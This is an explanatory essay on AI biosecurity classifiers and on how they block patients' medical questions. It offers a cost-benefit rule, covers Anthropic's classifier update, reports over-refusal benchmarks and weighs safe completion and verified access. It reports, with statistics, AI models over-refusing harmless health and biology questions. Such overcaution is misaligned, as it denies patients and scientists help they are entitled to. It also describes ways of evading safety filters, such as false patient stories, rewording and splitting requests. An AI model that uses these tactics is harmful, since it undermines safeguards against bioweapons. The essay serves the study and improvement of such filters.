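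Attackers could present research questions as medical ones, and would soon do so if a classifier let through every request that mentioned a patient. This is a good reason not to trust a user's stated purpose, but it doesn't justify blocking an answer that would be harmless whoever received it. Suppose the daughter asks how an experimental treatment uses a virus to attack tumours. A chatbot can explain that the modified virus infects cancer cells, destroys them and may alert the immune system. An attacker posing as her would learn no more than that. Instructions for modifying the virus could help an attacker, and the daughter doesn't need them to understand the treatment.

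Researchers could test the inference without anyone making anything dangerous. They could repeat one of the planning exercises with three groups: one with only the internet, one with a model that answers patients' questions but refuses laboratory and design work, and one with an unrestricted model. If the second group did no better than the first, that would be direct evidence that medical explanations add nothing to an attacker's abilities. If it did better, the transcripts would show which answers had helped. Companies already pay for such exercises, so adding a group would cost them fairly little.

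## Ways to separate medical explanation from dangerous biological assistance

If medical explanations give an attacker almost no help, a company should be able to provide them and still refuse to help with dangerous laboratory work. But in practice, its filters block some patients and miss some attackers. How many harmless questions a company should be willing to block depends on how much harm the blocking is likely to prevent.

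### A rule for deciding what to block

Blocking a class of questions is worthwhile if

*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

Here *p* is the share of the questions that come from people who intend harm, and *r* is how much blocking one of those questions lowers the chance that the harm happens. *H* is the size of that harm, and *c* is the harm done by wrongly blocking one question. The left side is the average harm prevented per question, and the right side is the average harm done to everyone else. The earlier test for withholding distressing information had no equivalent of *r*, so it did not account for people finding the same answer elsewhere.

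The table applies the rule to two classes of question. All the numbers are invented. *H* is the cost of an epidemic that kills a million people, with each death valued at $10 million.

| | Prognosis questions | Virology protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Share from attackers (*p*) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reduction in the chance of an epidemic (*r*) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm (*H*) | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
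| Cost of a wrongly blocked question (*c*) | $10 | $100 |
| Average harm prevented per question (*prH*) | $0.0001 | $10,000 |
| Is blocking worthwhile? | No | Yes |

One way to check whether such numbers are reasonable is to add them up over a year's requests. If people asked for a million virology protocols a year, blocking them all would, by these figures, prevent one epidemic every thousand years. Someone who finds that too high or too low can adjust *p* or *r*.

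Whether blocking virology protocol questions is worth the cost depends heavily on *r*, which combines how often the filter catches an attacker, how much the AI's answer would have helped, and how easily the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. If a downloadable model could replace all but a thousandth of that help, *r* would fall to 1 in 100 million, below the break-even value of 1 in 10 million. Blocking a question would then prevent only $10 of harm at a cost of $100.

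For prognosis questions, the break-even value is 1 in 100,000, the same value the table assumes for protocols. So even with these cautious numbers, blocking information about survival rates makes sense only if it is as useful to an attacker as instructions for working with a virus.

Nobody knows *H*, and the worst epidemic could be far worse than this one. But even if *H* were a thousand times larger, blocking a prognosis question would prevent only ten cents of harm. Uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe is a good reason for a company to be strict about protocols, but a poor reason to block questions that contribute almost nothing to one.

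A broad class can also pass the test even if most of the questions in it would fail on their own. Suppose a filter blocks all biology questions, and 99 in every hundred are about prognosis while one asks for a virology protocol. Blocking all hundred prevents about $10,000 of harm and costs $1,090, so the broad block passes. Blocking only the protocol would prevent almost as much harm and cost only $100. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 may well have passed the test in this way. The company had no precise filter at the time, but once a company can separate the two kinds of question, it should apply the test to each.

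### How Anthropic narrowed its classifier

Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 learns what to block and what to allow from written rules that the company calls a constitution. Before the August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote these rules to spell out which harmless uses are exempt, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

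Anthropic describes biology requests as a range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. At launch, the classifier also blocked a wide safety margin of questions that were very probably harmless, because attackers can reword a request to look a little more innocent. The update narrowed this margin, which will let more attackers through unless the classifier has also become more accurate, as Anthropic says it has.

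The earlier estimate that Fable 5 now diverts about 7% of the audit's questions comes from applying Anthropic's 85% cut in biology fallbacks to the 48.6% diverted in June. It is unreliable because the 85% is an average over all the biology that people bring to Anthropic's products, including university coursework and drug research, while the audit used short health questions from a search engine. Anthropic designed the update to help with everyday health questions in particular, so fallbacks may have fallen further for them. A 95% cut would put the rate at about 2%. But if the new classifier still reacts to words such as "survive" and "cancer", the cut may have been smaller, and a 70% cut would put the rate at about 15%.

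Anthropic also didn't publish the error rates that would show whether the classifier had improved. These include the share of harmless health questions it still blocks (the false positive rate) and the share of dangerous requests it let through before and after the change (the false negative rate). A more lenient classifier would also trigger fewer fallbacks, so without the false negative rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% drop came from leniency and how much from better discrimination between harmless and dangerous requests.

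Anthropic writes on its help page that biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates in September 2026, but this only compares biology with the company's other filters. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The developer of a health app may therefore have to pay for patients' questions that Fable never answered.

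Even a low false positive rate can mean that nearly all blocks are mistakes. In the table, one in 10,000 requests for virology protocols comes from an attacker. At that rate, a classifier that catches every attacker and wrongly blocks 1% of other requests would block about 100 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. For prognosis questions, it would block about 100,000. A filter therefore has to be extremely accurate to be worth using on questions that attackers hardly ever ask.

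An outside test of Fable 5.1, the next version, suggests that the filter was still broad after August, at least for professional work. LatchBio, which builds software for biologists, ran the model through its full set of biology benchmarks. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one collection, and the safeguards blocked all the long multi-step tasks. The safeguards never blocked tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, but they often blocked analyses of the human genome, including how gene variants affect a person's response to drugs.

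That last category overlaps with what patients ask. A woman whose genetic report mentions a variant that makes codeine less effective might want to know what it means for her pain relief. LatchBio tested data analysis, so its results don't show whether she would get an answer. Refusal rates also varied with the surrounding software. In one benchmark, the safeguards refused 16.8% of the time when Fable 5.1 ran inside Anthropic's own coding tool and 49.3% when it ran inside another program. A company that measures false positives only in its own app may underestimate them elsewhere.

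### Tests of whether models can tell the difference

Three tests published in 2026 measure both kinds of mistake, which is essential because a model can score perfectly on either one by refusing everything or nothing. For *BioTIER*, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, and at least three experts had to approve each one. The prompts fall into three tiers:

- Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts), such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for practically everyone.
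- Dual-use biomedical research (149 prompts), such as detailed methods for engineering viruses. Models should answer these only for verified scientists.
- Related biology (144 prompts), which includes ordinary biology and general questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. They counted a vague or generic reply as a refusal if it left out what the user had asked for, which most studies of over-refusal do not do.

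Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3% and 78.7%, but they also refused the most prompts from the other two tiers, at 96.4% and 95.5%. Their wrongful refusals were concentrated among harmless questions near the boundary, on subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons. Refusing these questions is more forgivable than diverting questions about breast cancer, and the pattern suggests that older Claude models, which lack Fable 5's broad classifier, mostly made mistakes on questions that really are borderline.

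Some evidence suggests that a company can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous and dual-use prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had apparently added a filter outside the model. In contrast, the strictest Claude models refused many harmless prompts but still answered many that they should have refused. More than 40% of those wrongly answered prompts shared a single theme, which the researchers keep secret for safety. Refusing dangerous prompts on that theme would probably protect the public more than refusing more borderline questions.

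*RefusalBench* tests what triggers a refusal using 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. Within each triple, the task stays the same and only the biological target changes. In one triple, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein involved in cancer in the harmless version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus* in the dual-use version. If a model refuses only the toxin version, the target must be the reason. Another 15 prompts ask for plainly harmful help that any safe model should refuse.

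Nine models on the *RefusalBench* leaderboard refused at least 95% of the plainly harmful prompts. Their refusal rates for the harmless versions ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the harmless versions and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77%. Both refused all the harmful and dual-use prompts, so the extra refusals did not measurably improve safety on this test.

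The ranking of the models depends on how one thinks they should handle dual-use research. The leaderboard subtracts a model's refusal rate for harmless prompts from its refusal rate for plainly harmful ones, which gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.92 out of 1. The original paper subtracts the harmless-prompt rate from the rate for dual-use prompts. Gemini refused only 17% of those in May, so it would score about 0.13 by that method. Grok scores well by both. Someone who thinks scientists need help with dual-use targets would prefer the leaderboard's method, while someone worried about skilled attackers would prefer the paper's.

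*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which can open files and carry out a task in many steps. It used 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task is to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom. One hazardous task is to help produce the protein in an attached file, with no mention in the request that the protein is a toxin. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents or their filters refused 7–74% of the routine tasks and 1–62% of the hazardous ones.

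Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hidden hazards, partly because the test was designed so that the routine tasks contain alarming words and the hazardous ones avoid them. The correlation between the two refusal rates (0.91) is more informative. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, as one would expect from filters that respond to wording. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

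| Test | Harmless items | Refusal of harmless items | Refusal of dangerous or dual-use items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BioTIER* | 144 questions about biology | 0–24% | 6–96% |
| *RefusalBench* | 47 protein-design tasks | 0–91% | 0–100% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 research tasks with data | 7–74% | 1–62% |

The first row is the most relevant to patients because *BioTIER*'s harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual, like patients' questions. The other tests consist of professional work that hardly any patient would request, so their high rates are a problem for scientists but weak evidence of whether a chatbot will explain a biopsy.

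None of the three varies the amount of practical detail requested, which would matter most for a medical filter. *RefusalBench* keeps the task constant and changes the organism. Researchers could instead ask about one organism in increasing practical detail, from "how does this virus attack a tumour?" to "how would a laboratory modify it?", to see whether a filter responds to the danger or only to the word "virus".

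### Filtering by topic, by detail or by answer

The simplest filter blocks whole topics. It is hard to evade, since someone who wants to grow a virus can't easily avoid the subject of viruses, but it also blocks the many patients who need to ask about the same subject. Limiting the filter to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins would still block some patients. Botulinum toxin, for instance, is on the American government's list of strictly regulated agents, but doctors also inject it for migraine and muscle spasms under brand names such as Botox. A filter based on that list could block a patient's question about the side effects of a routine treatment.

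Filtering by operational detail is more precise. An attacker needs quantities, materials, genetic sequences, the order of steps and help with troubleshooting. A patient who asks about an infection usually wants to know what it does, how it spreads and how doctors treat it. But *BioTIER* found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, so refusals could be more selective.

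Detail alone would be a bad criterion for a filter, because medical explanations often need exact steps and quantities. A parent may need to know exactly how to inject adrenaline into a child with a severe allergic reaction. The filter would have to look for detail about particular activities, such as growing, modifying or spreading a pathogen, or producing a toxin. It would still miss some early planning, such as a request to rank dozens of pathogens by how deadly they are. Such a request contains no laboratory steps, so it probably needs its own rule.

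Another choice is whether a filter should check the question or the answer. "Can you survive Ebola?" names a dangerous virus, but a good answer gives survival rates and explains why early treatment matters, none of which would help to make a weapon. A filter that checks only the answer would let it through. Such a filter would also be harder to bypass with a false story about a sick relative, because its decision would depend on the information the user would receive.

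Filters that check answers can cut users off partway, because chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it. This happened on 21 of the 500 questions in the June audit. LatchBio found the same problem with Fable 5.1. Outside LatchBio's biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun to work, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output (well over a thousand words). For health questions, a company could hold back the whole answer until the filter has finished. Patients would wait a few more seconds, which seems better than reading only half of a prognosis.

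An attacker could split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, and a filter that checks one answer at a time would miss the pattern. Examining the whole conversation would address this, but it can also hurt patients. Anthropic warns that if users return to Fable after being switched to another model, their original question may trigger a second switch because it is still part of the conversation. Someone who asked one question about a virus might then have her later questions about diet sent to the other model too.

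### Safe completion

Safe completion gives the harmless part of an answer and leaves out the dangerous detail, whereas all of these filters end in a choice between allowing and blocking. OpenAI introduced it as a training method with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training rewards the model for helpfulness and penalises content that breaks the safety rules, with larger penalties for more serious breaches. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to comply or refuse.

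This method suits medical questions well because the model doesn't have to work out who is asking. It can tell the user who says her father has pancreatic cancer how a virus treatment attacks tumours, and leave out how scientists alter the virus, whether or not her story is true. The method also suits requests that endanger the user, such as the one for a schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine.

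There is still little evidence that models do this reliably. GPT-5 refused two-thirds of the prompts in the hard subset of *Health-ORSC-Bench*, even though its training was meant to reduce such refusals. This is weak evidence about how it handles ordinary questions, but it shows that the training method doesn't eliminate refusal.

*RefusalBench* comes closest to an independent measurement because its judges recorded partial answers separately. Across all models and prompts, 15.8% of replies addressed the task but left out something substantial and added caveats. Half of the 18 leading models often replied this way to dual-use requests, which a study that counted only refusals would have missed. However, a partial answer is a safe completion only if it leaves out the dangerous part. Partial or evasive replies were somewhat more common for harmless prompts (18.0%) than for dual-use ones (13.5%),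 partly because models refused more of the dual-use prompts outright. Since many of these replies were to harmless prompts, many of the omissions had no safety benefit.

*BioTIER*'s scoring handles this problem well because it counts general information given in place of the requested details as a success when the details were dangerous and as a failure when they were harmless. Companies could use the same approach for health questions by having doctors list what a patient needs from an answer and biosecurity experts list what it must not contain.

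A filter in front of the model can also prevent a safe completion. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, so the model could not answer them selectively. It would make more sense to let borderline medical questions through and check the finished answer. Wintermute and colleagues found a hint that models can also recognise some dangers that filters miss. When asked to judge whether a task was safe, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5–19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when told only to do the work. The gain is small and most hazards still got through, so a company could not yet drop its filters and rely on the model's judgement.

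Safe completion could also produce more of the empty answers that patients find unhelpful. A model that has learned to omit risky details may become vague about everything, and the user may not notice. The model should therefore say what it has left out. A single sentence, such as "I haven't included how laboratories modify the virus", would let the daughter know that she has the full medical explanation.

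### Fallback with notice

Fallback lowers *c* in the decision rule by reducing the cost of each mistake, though it doesn't make the filter more accurate. If a refused prognosis question costs the user $10 and an answer from a slightly weaker model costs her 50 cents, a company can accept twenty times as many mistakes for the same protection. But fallback also lowers *r*, because an attacker gets an answer from the weaker model too. For survival rates, the weaker model gives the same figures, so *r* falls to zero and even the small cost to the user brings no benefit.

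The notice users see when they are switched to another model is worth keeping, since it tells them they can rephrase the question or try again. But a bare message about a safety block might alarm patients. It would be less frightening if it also said that the filter often stops ordinary health questions by mistake and that another model is answering.

### Verified access

Scientists who work with pathogens need the same details that a good filter should withhold from the public. Verified access lets a company check who they are and then loosen the safeguards for them. Anthropic says life science professionals can use Claude models with safeguards that permit more biology through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme now includes the company's most capable model for biology, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to vetted organisations. Anthropic keeps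 participants' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

Under the decision rule, verification can work because it lowers *p*, the share of requests that come from attackers. In the table's example, one in 10,000 requests for a virology protocol came from an attacker, and blocking was clearly worthwhile. If verification reduced that share to one in 10 million, blocking would prevent only $10 of harm per request and cost a legitimate scientist $100, so the company should answer. On these invented numbers, verification has to cut the attackers' share at least a hundredfold to justify lifting the block.

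*BioTIER* recommends verified access for its middle tier but lists several obstacles. Scientists may share their login details, outsiders may fake an affiliation, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. Checking someone's identity also doesn't reveal what they intend, and the attacker Anthropic fears most is a trained scientist employed at a legitimate institute. Access has also been uneven. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, so a vaccine researcher in Nairobi would have been limited to the public models.

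Patients get almost nothing from these programmes, and extending the programmes to them would not help much. A scientist's employer can confirm her work, and she can wait some weeks for approval because she will use the model for years. A patient who opens an alarming test result on a Friday evening needs an explanation that night. She has no credential that proves she is ill, and her daughter, who may be asking for her, has even less proof. If proof were required, patients would have to give a technology company their diagnosis and an identity document, and the people least able to do so would often also lack a doctor.

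A patient's identity doesn't affect whether a medical explanation is dangerous. Verifying identity makes sense for a virology protocol because it is safe to give to some people but not others. The median survival for pancreatic cancer is safe to give to anyone, including an attacker, so there is no reason to verify who is asking. If a filter blocks such a question, the company needs to correct the filter.

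If companies gave verified clinicians fuller access, the clinicians could pass on some of the benefit, but only to patients who can reach them. Verified access might also slow improvements for everyone else. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists clinicians, students, educators and researchers among those whom broad refusals can hurt. Professionals are likely to complain loudly and precisely about a bad filter. Once they can bypass it, the company will get complaints mostly from patients, who may not know why their question was refused or that the company would want to hear about it.
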